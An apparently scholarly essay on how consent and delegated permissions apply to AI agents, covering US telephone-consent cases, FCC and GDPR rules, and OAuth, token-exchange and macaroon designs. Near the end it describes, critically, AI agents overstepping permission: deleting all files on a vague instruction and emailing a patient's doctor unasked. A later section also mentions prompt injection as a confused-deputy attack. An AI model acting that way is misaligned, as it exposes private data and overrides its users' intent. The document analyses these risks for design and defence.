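Ashley Gager gave Dell her mobile number around December 2007, when she applied for credit to buy computer equipment. She later defaulted, and Dell began leaving recorded messages. In December 2010 she wrote to ask the company to stop. By her account, Dell used an automatic dialling system to call her about forty more times over the next three weeks. Dell argued that Congress had given people no right to withdraw consent, and that Gager should have objected when she filled in the application.

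Writing for the Third Circuit in *Gager v. Dell Financial Services, LLC*, Roth (2013) rejected both arguments. Congress had not redefined "consent", so the word kept its ordinary legal meaning. In personal injury law, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and it ends once the other side knows, or has reason to know, that the person is no longer willing. The court also read the act's silence in favour of consumers, because Congress had passed it to protect them.

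Four years later the Second Circuit reached the opposite result where the consent was part of a contract. Alberto Reyes leased a car in 2012, and the lease allowed the finance company, Lincoln, to contact him by several methods, including "prerecorded or artificial voice messages". He stopped paying and, by his account, wrote to Lincoln in June 2013 asking it not to phone him. Lincoln denied receiving the letter. It called him 141 times with a person on the line and 389 times with a recording.

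Walker (2017), in *Reyes v. Lincoln Automotive Fin. Servs*, accepted that a jury could believe Reyes about the letter, but held that the letter made no difference. Gager had consented freely and got nothing specific in exchange, whereas Reyes had consented as part of a bargain. One party to a contract can't remove a term without the other's agreement. The court acknowledged the worry that businesses would put such terms in all their standard contracts, but thought this was for Congress to deal with.

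Royal (2020) adopted the same rule for the Eleventh Circuit in *Linda Medley v. Dish Network, LLC*. Medley had a two-year contract for satellite television that let Dish make automated calls about her account or to recover what she owed. After she went bankrupt, Dish kept charging her $5 a month for a service she had paused. Her lawyers sent faxes saying that she revoked any consent "forever", but Dish made six automated calls after the first fax. She lost this part of her case because the consent was a term of the contract, so she could not revoke it on her own.

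The reasoning in *Reyes* and *Medley* is weaker than it looks. A party can't rewrite a contract alone, but agency law shows that this needn't make a permission irrevocable. Under section 3.10, a principal who has promised to keep an agent on can still dismiss the agent and pay damages. A court could likewise have let Reyes stop the calls and left Lincoln to prove its losses. Lincoln's best reply is that its right to call resembled a power given as security, since it existed to help recover a debt.

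Reyes agreed to "artificial voice messages" in 2012, and the FCC has since ruled that AI voices are artificial. Under the rule, a customer with the same term in a long contract might be unable to refuse calls from a debt collector's AI, even though nobody had that in mind when he signed. He could argue that a conversation isn't a "message". The dental patient is in a better position because she only mentioned her number at a desk, without bargaining for anything. That would change if the clinic put a similar term into a treatment plan and a court treated it as part of the bargain.

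A permission may expire even if the person who gave it can't revoke it. Judge Grant, who agreed with the result in *Medley*, wrote separately that Dish had no right to call Medley "for any reason, for eternity". Medley had allowed calls about her account and her debt. Once the bankruptcy court had cancelled the debt, Dish may have had nothing left that it was allowed to call about. Medley's lawyers hadn't made this argument, so the court didn't decide it.

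### The FCC's new rule

The FCC's own rule on revocation changed in November. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, the FCC released the new version on 1 October 2026, with an effective date of 25 November. It makes two main changes:

- If a person opts out in response to an informational call, such as an appointment reminder, the caller may treat this as covering only that category of informational call. Opting out of a marketing call still ends consent to all automated marketing from that caller.
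- The caller may choose how people must opt out, as long as it clearly discloses the method in the call or text. It can require them to use an automated voice or keypad menu, to reply to a text with a standard word such as "stop", or to use a website or phone number it provides. A caller that chooses none of these must accept any reasonable method, as every caller previously had to.

A caller must act on a request within a reasonable time, and at most ten business days.

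The first change replaces a stricter rule from 2024, under which one request would have stopped all automated calls that need consent. The FCC had postponed that rule twice, most recently to 31 January 2027. In a September draft of the order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the FCC reasoned that someone who opts out of payment reminders may still want fraud alerts or news of a power cut, and may not realise that one request would stop them all. Banks and consumer groups both supported the change, though some wanted to require callers to offer a way to stop everything at once. The FCC is taking comments on that idea, and on a shorter deadline for acting on requests, until 28 December.

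The second change is harder to defend when the caller is a conversational AI. The FCC justified it by saying that people phrase opt-out requests in unpredictable ways, so businesses need staff to read them. But an AI that can rearrange an appointment can usually understand "please don't ring me again". If the clinic names a web page as the only way to opt out, the rule appears to let it ignore a patient who says that during the call.

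After *McLaughlin*, a court could follow *Gager* instead of the FCC's reading. Gager revoked her consent by letter, and under that decision consent ends once the caller has reason to know that the person is no longer willing to be called. The clinic would be wise to have its AI act on any clear request to stop.

### Withdrawing and refreshing consent in the EU

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the controller must tell people that they can withdraw before they give consent. The EDPB's guidelines on consent describe a festival that sells tickets online and asks for consent to marketing with a click, but accepts withdrawals only by phone during office hours. This breaks the rule, even though the call is free. The article makes no exception for consent given as part of a contract, so an argument like Lincoln's would fail.

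If a patient withdraws consent, anything the clinic has already done with her data remains lawful, but it must stop the processing and, unless another legal ground allows it to keep the data, delete them. In variant (c), if a patient agreed to let the clinic use her calls as training data and later changes her mind, the clinic can delete the transcripts, but a model already trained on them may be much harder to correct.

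The GDPR sets no time limit on consent. According to the EDPB, how long consent lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent and what the person expects. The EDPB recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals and giving people all the information again, though the law doesn't require this. The practice suits a clinic that is about to install an AI, because a patient who last heard about her data in 2023 would learn about the new system and could refuse.

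When a clinic asks patients to renew their consent, many won't answer, and the clinic then has to decide how to treat their silence. If the old consent was valid and nothing important has changed, the clinic may keep relying on it. If the change was considerable, the clinic can't treat silence as consent, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act.

### Revoking for the AI alone

A patient may be happy for the receptionist to ring her but not want calls from the AI. In principle, she can withdraw the part of her permission that covers the AI and leave the rest in place, because someone who can waive a claim can also waive only part of it.

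In US telephone law, a company can normally still have a person call someone who has withdrawn consent to automated calls. Dell complained that it might never be able to contact Gager if she could withdraw her consent. Judge Roth replied that the company could still have a live person call her. If Reyes had been free to revoke his consent, his letter would have made the 389 recorded calls unlawful but not the other 141, provided that an employee dialled them by hand.

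The FCC's new categories are less helpful to a patient who would accept a recorded message giving her appointment time but refuse a conversation with an AI. The FCC's examples of categories are all subjects, such as payment reminders and fraud alerts, so a clinic could reasonably log her request as "no appointment reminders", which would stop the recorded messages too.

Under EU law, the patient's options depend on the clinic's legal ground for using her data. If the clinic relies on her consent to record and transcribe calls, she can withdraw that consent and still let it use her number. If it relies on its contract with her, she has no consent to withdraw and no general right to object, because Article 21 of the GDPR gives that right only when the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task, or uses the data for direct marketing. Article 22 doesn't help her either, because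 it covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a reminder is too minor to qualify.

The patient's permission allows the clinic to have a person call her, but does not oblige it to employ a receptionist. If the AI has replaced the whole front desk and she refuses its calls, she may get no reminders. For a dental check-up, this is a small loss. Where people depend on the service, as with benefits or emergency care, a right to refuse the AI is of little use unless someone also has a duty to provide a human alternative.

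A principal is in a stronger position than the patient. The clinic can tell its receptionist to make the calls herself, and she must do so or give up the job.

### Limits that nobody stated

Permission given to a human process comes with an unwritten limit, because a person can make only so many calls or read only so many files in a day. An AI can remove that limit even if the wording of the permission stays the same.

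The legal scholar Harry Surden analysed such limits in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). He argued that society protects privacy partly through law and partly through the difficulty and expense of invading it. If following everyone around is impractical, people enjoy much the same protection as if the law forbade it, so legislators have no reason to pass a law. When technology makes surveillance easier and cheaper, the protection disappears, although no one has decided that it should. Surden wanted policymakers to look for such protections before new technology removes them.

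The U.S. Supreme Court had relied on a similar idea in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A journalist and a press group asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Court refused the request, even though much of the information in such records is already public in courthouses and police stations around the country. It saw a great difference between papers that someone might find after a long search and a computerised summary in one place, and held that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered papers.

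*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied similar reasoning to surveillance. The FBI was investigating a series of robberies and obtained phone company records that placed Timothy Carpenter's phone at 12,898 points over 127 days. Under earlier cases, people generally had no constitutional protection for information they had given a company. The Court held, five to four, that police generally need a warrant for such records. Police had always been able to follow a suspect briefly, but doing so for months was difficult and expensive, and people did not expect it. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, saw no good reason to treat these records differently from other business records that police could already obtain.

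Both cases show that courts can treat the difficulty of doing something as a protection people are entitled to rely on. But neither was about consent, and neither binds a dental clinic, because one concerned a law on government records and the other the Constitution's limits on searches.

### The argument from scale

Applied to permissions, the argument runs as follows.

1. When the grantor gave the permission, the limits of human labour kept its use within certain bounds.
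2. She relied on those bounds, in the sense that she would otherwise have set a limit herself.
3. The holder knew this or could have worked it out.
4. The AI removes the bounds, and the holder has put nothing in their place.

Therefore the permission doesn't cover use far beyond those bounds.

Suppose a hospital lets an insurer's clerk open patients' files "as needed to check claims". The clerk can review 40 files a day, so at 250 working days a year he would need a century to read all of the hospital's one million files. The insurer then replaces him with an AI that reviews 40,000 a day and finishes them all in 25 working days.

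The clerk didn't have time to read every file. He opened one only if a claim looked odd, so the hospital had no need to define "as needed" more exactly. The AI will read every file, including those of patients whose claims are ordinary. Because it reads more files, it will also make more mistakes at the same error rate. If the clerk and the AI each wrongly flag one file in 200, the clerk wrongly flags 50 people in a year, and the AI wrongly flags 5,000 in five weeks.

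The third premise is the easiest to attack, because an unstated limit may be impossible to know. The hospital never mentioned a limit of 40 files a day. It would hardly have objected if the insurer had hired a second clerk or given the first one a faster computer. If every gain in speed ended a permission, no one relying on a permission could safely buy faster equipment.

This objection shows that the limit is vague, but people often have to apply vague limits. A court can decide that twenty years is too long to wait before using a permission without naming the day it expired. A thousandfold increase is not a borderline case, and the insurer could settle any doubt by asking the hospital. Gradual growth is harder to judge. If the insurer doubles its capacity every year for ten years, no single step looks important, so it should compare its present use with what the hospital first agreed to,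 not with last year's use. The argument doesn't establish whether a tenfold increase is too much, so it is more useful for deciding when a permission holder should ask than for setting an exact limit.

A second objection is that efficiency alone wrongs no one. If the clerk may open any file he needs, opening one wrongs nobody, and neither does opening 40,000. On this view, the hospital's real complaint must be about something else, such as mistakes or snooping.

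Some permissions do work this way. If the dental clinic's AI calls all 4,000 patients in an hour, when the receptionist would have taken weeks, each patient still gets one reminder. Nobody loses anything or has reason to complain about the speed.

Permission to do something once or occasionally needn't be permission to do it without limit. Someone who tells a neighbour to help himself to apples has permitted him to take any apple, but the neighbour would be wrong to strip the orchard with a harvesting machine. Quantity can also change what a person learns. One location record shows that Carpenter's phone was near a certain mast, while thousands show where he sleeps and whom he visits. So the number of acts matters when their effects add up for the same person, or when the holder can combine the results. The insurer's AI can combine results if it compares a million files with one another,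 which the hospital never had reason to consider.

The insurer has access only because the hospital granted it, and the hospital may grant as much or as little as it likes. In other cases, people rely on limits they have no right to. A driver who speeds because there are few police can't complain about a speed camera, since the police never needed the driver's permission to enforce the law.

The argument from scale is best understood as a case of changed circumstances. The hospital's permission need not end altogether, since the clerk could come back tomorrow and open 40 files, and so could the AI. But permission to search the whole archive has ended, or never existed. Section 3.09 suggests that the insurer should consider what a hospital that agreed to a clerk would say about the AI, and ask the hospital if the answer isn't clear.

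### The patient who left two years ago

In variant (e), the AI phones the patient even though she left the clinic two years earlier. Suppose it tells her she is overdue for a check-up.

The patient set no end date for her permission, so it didn't expire on a particular day. She may have revoked it without using the word "revoke". It would have been enough to tell the receptionist that she was changing dentists and wanted no more calls. Merely not coming back probably wouldn't have been enough. In *Van Patten*, the Ninth Circuit held that a gym member had not clearly revoked his consent to the gym's texts by cancelling his membership.

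She has a better argument under Judge Grant's reasoning in *Medley*. She gave her number for calls about appointments and no longer has any, so that purpose is complete, just as Medley's debt was gone. The clinic could reply that a check-up reminder invites her to make a new appointment, but two years after she left, that is closer to trying to win back a customer. The words she used would not cover a call about the bill for her last visit any better, although the clinic may have other grounds for making it.

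The test in section 3.09 leads to the same result, if the clinic has notice that she left. Anyone who knew that a patient had asked the clinic two years ago to send her records to another dentist would conclude that she had changed dentists and no longer wanted reminders. One missed check-up would not be enough to conclude this, because she might just be busy.

Using an AI changes how the clinic can know that the patient has left. A receptionist might remember her leaving, but the AI has only the clinic's files. If those files contain her letter asking to transfer her records, the clinic can't excuse the call by saying that the AI had no information about her departure. An AI can also search the files for signs that a patient has left, which a receptionist never had time to do, so the clinic has less excuse for overlooking the letter than it had when people made the calls.

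The number may also belong to someone else by now, because phone companies reassign old numbers, and the patient's consent doesn't cover the new holder. The FCC points callers to a database that shows whether a number may have been reassigned since a given date. A clinic with a two-year-old list should check its numbers against that database before the AI calls them.

In the EU, the clinic may have to keep a former patient's dental records for years, but a duty to store them doesn't allow it to keep using her number for reminders. That purpose ended when she left, so the clinic should take her off the calling list whether a person or an AI makes the calls.

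## How software records what an agent may do

The clinic's files may contain a letter showing that a patient has left, but another company can't read them. When the clinic's AI asks the pharmacy's portal for something, as in variant (d), the portal receives only the request and whatever credential comes with it. A password shows only that whoever entered it knew it. Newer credentials can also record who is acting, for whom and for how long, and engineers are now extending them to AI agents.

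### How a user lets software act for her

OAuth 2.0, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is a widely used alternative to sharing a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists what goes wrong when a user gives software her password. The software has to store it, and can then do far more than its task requires for as long as the password works. She can't shut out one program without changing the password for all of them. A thief who breaks into any of the programs gets everything the password protects.

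With OAuth, the software gets its own credential, called an *access token*. Suppose the pharmacy supports OAuth and the clinic's manager has an account there. She wants the AI to check on prescriptions, and the usual process runs as follows:

1. The AI's software sends her browser to the pharmacy's authorization server, with a request that lists the access it wants.
2. She logs in there, so the AI never receives her password. A consent screen shows her the name of the software and the access it has requested, and she approves.
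3. The server sends her browser back to the AI's software with a temporary code.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token.
5. It presents the token with each request to the portal, which checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

In OAuth, "scope" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this subject. It is a list of text labels, such as `prescriptions.read`, each of which adds some access. The operator of the authorization server defines the labels. The access token also expires, often after a short time.

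For variant (d), the main advantage of OAuth is that the pharmacy takes part. The manager approves the access, and the pharmacy's server issues the token. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit required authorization from both the account holder and the platform. An OAuth token is evidence of both, while a borrowed password is evidence only that the pharmacy once authorized the receptionist.

When the access token expires, the portal rejects it. If the server issued a *refresh token*, the software can present it to get a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one, without showing the manager another consent screen. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, continued access while the user is away was a key requirement for OAuth. If each access token lasts an hour and the AI runs continuously, one click can lead to 8,760 tokens in a year.

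### Impersonation and delegation

Software can also exchange one token for another, for example when it needs to call a second service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the standard for this, and it distinguishes two ways of acting for someone. In *impersonation*, the AI receives some or all of the receptionist's rights, and the portal can't tell the AI from her. In *delegation*, the AI keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both of them.

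A delegation token names the person in a field called `sub`, for subject, and the party acting for her in a field called `act`, for actor. The relevant parts of the two tokens might look like this:

- **Impersonation:** `sub: receptionist@clinic.example`
- **Delegation:** `sub: receptionist@clinic.example`, `act: ai-desk@clinic.example`

The difference matters if the AI orders the wrong drug. With the impersonation token, the pharmacy's records show that the receptionist ordered it.

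Variant (d) is impersonation without any token, because the AI types the receptionist's password into a web page. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that agents operating web pages this way bypass the controls services have built for requests from software. The pharmacy might not object to impersonation it had agreed to, and RFC 8693 allows services to limit impersonation by scope, by time or to a single use. But a pharmacy that wants different rules for an AI needs to know when it is dealing with one.

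The standard also has a `may_act` field, which names a party allowed to act for the person the token describes. If the pharmacy gave the receptionist a token whose `may_act` field named the clinic's AI, that would settle whether her access was personal. The field is optional, so its absence would prove much less.

If the AI passes the task to another agent, a new token can list the whole chain of actors, with the current one first. However, under RFC 8693 a service must ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The pharmacy can use the list to trace a mistake, but it can't refuse a request because it distrusts an earlier agent.

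### Passing on less access

An agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the access that part needs. *Attenuation* is the rule that each onward grant can narrow the previous one but never widen it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential, the macaroon, that enforces this rule cryptographically. Anyone who holds one can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer.

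The method uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can easily compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the pharmacy has a secret key *k*.

1. The pharmacy gives the clinic a macaroon with an identifier, *id*, and the code *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*).
2. The clinic adds the caveat *c*₁, "prescription 30518 only", and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁). It gives its AI the identifier, the caveat and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
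3. The AI adds *c*₂, "before 18:00 today", computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂), and passes the result to a second agent without *s*₁.
4. When the second agent makes a request, the pharmacy uses *k* to recompute the codes from the start. It accepts the request only if the final code matches *s*₂ and the request satisfies both caveats.

The second agent can add another caveat, but it can't remove the 18:00 limit, because that would require *s*₁. If it adds a later deadline, the earlier one still applies. Madden (2024) describes the same rule for macaroons used with OAuth, but lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

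Token exchange can also narrow access at each step, but the agent has to ask an authorization server for each new token. South notes that this makes access easier to control and revoke, though it adds some delay. Macaroons avoid the delay, but the issuer may not know who holds the narrower versions, so they are harder to revoke.

Attenuation limits how much authority an agent can pass on, but it doesn't establish that the agent was allowed to pass on any. If a surgeon lets a colleague perform a smaller operation than the patient agreed to, the patient still hasn't consented to the change of surgeon.

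Separate limits can also add up to more than the user approved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates to two other agents, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it.

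### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even if nobody has stolen a credential. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers used its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output.

*The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, explains how this went wrong. The compiler also recorded customers' usage in a billing file that customers could not change. A customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system let it overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

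The operating system checked the compiler's authority when it should have checked the customer's. The incident convinced Hardy that computers need *capabilities*, which are credentials that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. Under that system, the customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

An AI receptionist can make the same mistake. Suppose its token covers all the clinic's prescriptions, and a caller asks what medicine is waiting for his neighbour. The portal accepts the token, and the AI reads out the answer even though the caller has no right to it.

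The request doesn't have to come from a caller. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or a document, and the AI follows them with its user's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of the confused deputy problem. The clinic could reduce the danger by giving the AI a separate token for each call, limited to the records of the patient on the line. The clinic would still need a reliable way to identify her.

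### Signed delegation and plain-language limits

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes a signed record of the delegation. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers her agent there and signs a *delegation token*. This token refers to two others, one identifying her and one identifying the agent. It can also include the agent's goal, an expiry time and where a service can check whether she has revoked it.

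The agent's token can also list what the agent is unable to do. In one of the paper's examples, an AI logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the AI can read only text. It recommends a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks a standard warning that the AI did not use all the information. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

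The proposal distinguishes limits on resources, such as folders, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a report. Ordinary software can reliably keep an agent out of a folder, but rules for an open-ended task are hard to write. The user would therefore write an instruction in plain language, a language model would turn it into a list of resources, and she would approve the list. For example, she might allow access to everything about "projectAlpha" except the financial folders. The model has to judge which folders those are, and she has to notice any mistakes. The list also doesn't determine what the agent may do with a document after opening it.

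South's OpenID Foundation paper finds that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses tools within one company while its user is present. They work less well when the agent acts hours later, deals with other companies or delegates to other agents. For delayed tasks, the paper recommends a protocol that sends an approval request to the user's phone and lets the agent do other work while it waits. Someone still has to decide which actions need approval, since people who receive too many requests stop reading them.

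The paper also suggests limiting how many operations an agent may perform, because a time limit does little to restrain a fast agent. At ten lookups a second, an AI could make 36,000 in an hour. A grant for three lookups would end after the third. A cap on operations would restore a limit that a human receptionist's working speed used to set, but someone would have to choose the number.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a website where users choose what data each of their agents may access. In their example settings, a highly trusted agent gets two hours from its first access, a medium-trust agent gets one hour, and a low-trust agent gets five minutes. The site enforces these limits, but the user has to judge how much to trust each agent.

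### Payment mandates

Payments are easier to describe exactly than most tasks, because each has an amount and a recipient. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, records a user's approval in two digitally signed documents. An *Intent Mandate* contains her instruction, such as "buy a box of medium gloves for under $20". When the agent finds a suitable box, she approves that specific purchase by signing a *Cart Mandate*. If she authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase exactly meets her conditions.

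The Cart Mandate therefore limits the agent to a particular purchase, and the Intent Mandate records what she asked for. Software can check the size and the price, but if she asked for "good gloves at a fair price", someone or something has to decide what counts as good and fair, and a signature doesn't make that decision more accurate.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose tying each approval to a code computed from the payer, recipient, amount and other details, so changing any of them requires a new approval. Their system also checks whether the agent's authority is still current when it makes the payment. They work for ChainIT, which sells the system, and their paper describes its design. An organisation using the system must still write the rules for which payments to allow.

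### Delegation types, chains and revocation

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) object that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. They define six types of delegation, which a system can combine. The examples show how each type might apply to the pharmacy's portal.

| Type | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None beyond the user's own rights | The AI may do anything the receptionist may do |
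| Scoped | Certain actions or resources | It may read prescriptions but not place orders |
| Conditional | Certain circumstances | It may enter only from the clinic's network |
| Depth-bounded | A maximum number of onward grants | It may not pass the access to another agent |
| Temporal | A period | Its access ends on Friday |
| Group | Approval by several people | The manager and a dentist must both agree |

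They propose checking each request against a live map of users, agents and permissions. An agent can open a file only if, at that moment, a chain of delegation connects it to a person who may open the file herself and it has an active session in the part of the organisation the file belongs to. If the receptionist loses her own access, an AI that relies solely on hers loses its access too. This fits variant (d) well, since the receptionist may leave once the AI has taken over her desk.

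However, the map has to be up to date. If nobody records that the receptionist has left, the AI keeps its access. Ibrahim and Li also assume that everyone trusts one central system, which is more realistic within a company than between a clinic and a pharmacy. They leave each organisation to decide when one scope counts as narrower than another.

Other work from 2026, which Zhou and Zhang survey, adds limits at different points:

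- **AIP** ties delegated authority to specific requests through signed credentials. Someone still has to choose which requests to authorize.
- **CAPMAS** matches permissions to the meaning of a task and then uses macaroons to stop later agents from widening them. The cryptography can't correct a bad match at the start.
- **VERA** removes individual links from a map of delegations. An agent that two people have authorized keeps its access when one of them withdraws, as long as the other's authorization is independent.

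VERA's rule makes sense for an agent that two departments share, but it would be wrong if the clinic required both people to agree. The clinic therefore has to decide what their approvals mean before software can apply the rule.

### Standards work at the IETF and NIST

OAuth and token exchange are IETF standards, but they give developers no consistent way to identify AI agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal made to the IETF in April, would standardise how different kinds of token record that one party is acting for another and what type of party is acting. That version expired on 1 November, and IETF drafts have no official force unless the IETF later adopts them.

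South describes another IETF proposal, Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent add a cryptographic signature to its requests to a website. The signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, so a site can admit agents from companies it trusts and block unknown ones. The signature doesn't show that a user asked for a particular visit.

The Model Context Protocol, a leading standard for connecting AI models to tools, requires a newer version of OAuth. Ibrahim and Li note that this version improves security but handles delegation and scope the same way as the old one.

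NIST's SP 800-162, which South refers to, describes a more general design that separates the software that makes an access decision from the software that enforces it. The pharmacy's portal would intercept each request, and a separate service would decide whether to allow it. The pharmacy could then change its rules for AI agents in one place, but it would still have to write them.

### What a scope leaves out

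A scope such as `files.read` specifies a kind of access, but usually not the task, the people who may receive the results or the event that should end the access. Permissions between people often depend on these details. The dental patient gave her number for contact "about appointments", and a hospital might open its files to an insurer "as needed to check claims".

Zhou and Zhang show how software can lose such details even when the user has stated them. A user approves sending a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then issues a credential that permits the agent to "send mail". The mail service finds the credential valid and would let the agent send the summary to Bob, or send Alice something else. They express the requirement that this breaks as a relation between two sets:

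*effects that the controls allow* ⊆ *effects that the user approved*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set must also be in the second. The controls may block some things the user approved, which is only inconvenient, but allowing even one thing she did not approve would extend her permission.

OAuth lets the operator of the authorization server define the scopes, so the pharmacy could create more precise ones, such as one for each prescription. But a clinic that handles fifty prescriptions a day would then need fifty approvals a day, or a rule that approves them automatically.

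### A grant for the pharmacy's portal

Suppose a patient calls the clinic to ask whether prescription 30518 is ready, and the AI needs to look it up. The table compares the receptionist's shared password with an ordinary OAuth token and a more detailed grant.

| | Shared password | Ordinary OAuth token | Detailed grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is acting | Apparently the receptionist | The clinic's AI software | The clinic's AI, on behalf of the manager |
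| Task | Not stated | Not stated | Find out whether prescription 30518 is ready |
| Access | Everything the receptionist can do | `prescriptions.read` | The status of prescription 30518 |
| Recipient of the answer | Not stated | Not stated | The patient named on the prescription |
| Onward grants | Anyone who learns the password can use it | Not stated | None |
| End | When someone changes the password or closes the account | After an hour, unless the software refreshes it | When the patient has her answer or withdraws the request, and at 18:00 on 8 December 2026 at the latest |

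The pharmacy can enforce much of the detailed grant. It can check which agent is asking, refuse requests about other prescriptions and reject the token after 18:00. It can't check whom the AI tells, because that conversation happens on the clinic's phone. It also can't tell when the patient has received her answer unless the clinic reports it.

The clinic therefore has to enforce the remaining terms itself. It could let the AI give the answer only on a call to the number in the patient's file, and have its software cancel the token when the call ends. If neither company does this, the grant doesn't stop the AI from telling someone else. It still records what the manager approved, which would help settle a later dispute.

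### Tokens and consent can end at different times

A token is evidence of permission, like the signed form in the clinic's filing cabinet. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request.

Suppose the pharmacy issues a one-hour access token at 10:00, and the manager withdraws her approval at 10:05. If the portal looks up each token in a central record, it can refuse the next request. But some tokens contain signed details that a service can check without a lookup, and a portal that relies on such a token may accept it until 11:00. If nobody cancels the refresh token, the AI can keep getting new access tokens after that.

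Exchanged tokens can last even longer. Under RFC 8693, the new token is not closely linked to the one it replaced, and cancelling the old one doesn't automatically cancel the new one. South calls revocation across such chains a "largely unsolved" problem.

Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revocation, even when it is prompt, depends on how far the agent has got. Revocation can stop the AI from reading another prescription, but it doesn't erase what the AI has already stored. If the AI has sent the pharmacy an order, only the pharmacy can stop that order. If the AI has already told someone about the patient's medicine, nobody can undo the disclosure.

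Consent can also end without being revoked in the software. The patient may tell her dentist in person that she has found the medicine elsewhere and no longer wants the clinic to ask about it, but the token remains valid because no one has updated the system.

Conversely, an expired token doesn't prove that consent has ended. Hardt notes that an access token may have a shorter lifetime than the user authorized. Services keep lifetimes short partly so that a stolen token soon stops working. One example token in RFC 8693 lasts a minute. If the manager approved the AI's access for the whole week, her approval continues when a token expires on Monday morning, but the pharmacy still requires a new token before the AI can enter the portal.

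The patient's own consent may not appear in any of these records. The manager approved the AI's access and the pharmacy issued the token, so the token is evidence of what they permitted, but it doesn't show whether the patient agreed to let an AI look up her medicine.

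## How an AI agent should read the permission it has been given

A valid token lets the clinic's AI into the pharmacy's portal, but the AI must still decide what to do there. Suppose the manager tells it to "sort out" a patient's prescription. It could check the status, order a refill or write to the doctor who prescribed the medicine, and the token might allow all of these. Under one rule, the AI would do whatever the token allows. Under another, it would do what a reasonable person would think the manager wanted. Under a more cautious rule, it would ask whenever the person who gave the permission did not foresee an AI using it.

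### Following the credential

If the AI may do whatever its credential allows, everyone can find out its limits in advance. The pharmacy can read the list of scopes, software can enforce the list, and a court can compare it with the logs. The AI doesn't have to guess what the manager intended, so a caller with a clever story can't persuade it that the manager meant to allow more. The rule also gives whoever issues a credential a good reason to keep it narrow.

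The credential rule, which treats access as permission, goes wrong because credentials usually allow more than the task requires. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). The credential rule would permit this because the assistant had the access it needed to delete them.

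Inherited credentials are worse in this respect. The pharmacy could give a receptionist a broad login because she knew what her job was and had her own reasons to behave, but nobody set that login's limits with an AI in mind.

### Reading the permission as the grantor meant it

Agency law uses a rule of reasonable interpretation. Under section 2.02 of the *Restatement of Agency*, an agent has actual authority to take actions that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as actions "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives".

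An agent must interpret the principal's instructions reasonably. If she knows what the principal means, she must follow that meaning, even if the words would ordinarily mean something else. If she doesn't know, she must read the words as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context and her duty of loyalty. She therefore can't use a loophole in her instructions for her own benefit and claim that she was interpreting them.

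This rule can make a permission narrower or wider than its wording. A receptionist told to "order whatever we need" does not have permission to order a new car for the clinic. But if the manager tells her to send a crown back to the dental laboratory, she may book a courier and give him the laboratory's address without being told to, because an assistant that asked about every such step would be almost useless.

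Section 2.02 applies to the clinic's staff and not to its AI, because the law treats software as an instrument. The section is still a good standard for the AI's designers, but "a reasonable person in the agent's position" is hard to apply to an AI because its position is so unusual. For example, it may have read every file in the clinic and still not know that the manager was joking.

The rule goes wrong when a guess about what someone wants turns into a decision about what would be good for her. Suppose a patient cancels for the third time and mentions that back pain makes the dentist's chair unbearable. The AI has a general instruction to help patients keep their appointments, so it emails her doctor to ask about pain relief. Someone might sincerely call this helpful, and the patient might even be grateful, but she had not agreed to let the clinic discuss her back with anyone. A receptionist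 could make the same mistake once, but an AI would probably repeat it with every patient who mentioned a bad back until someone noticed.

### Asking whenever nobody foresaw an AI

Asking the patient now gives her the choice she would have had in 2023 if she had known about AI callers, and one answer can apply to hundreds of later calls. It also puts the burden on the clinic, which chose the change and profits from it.

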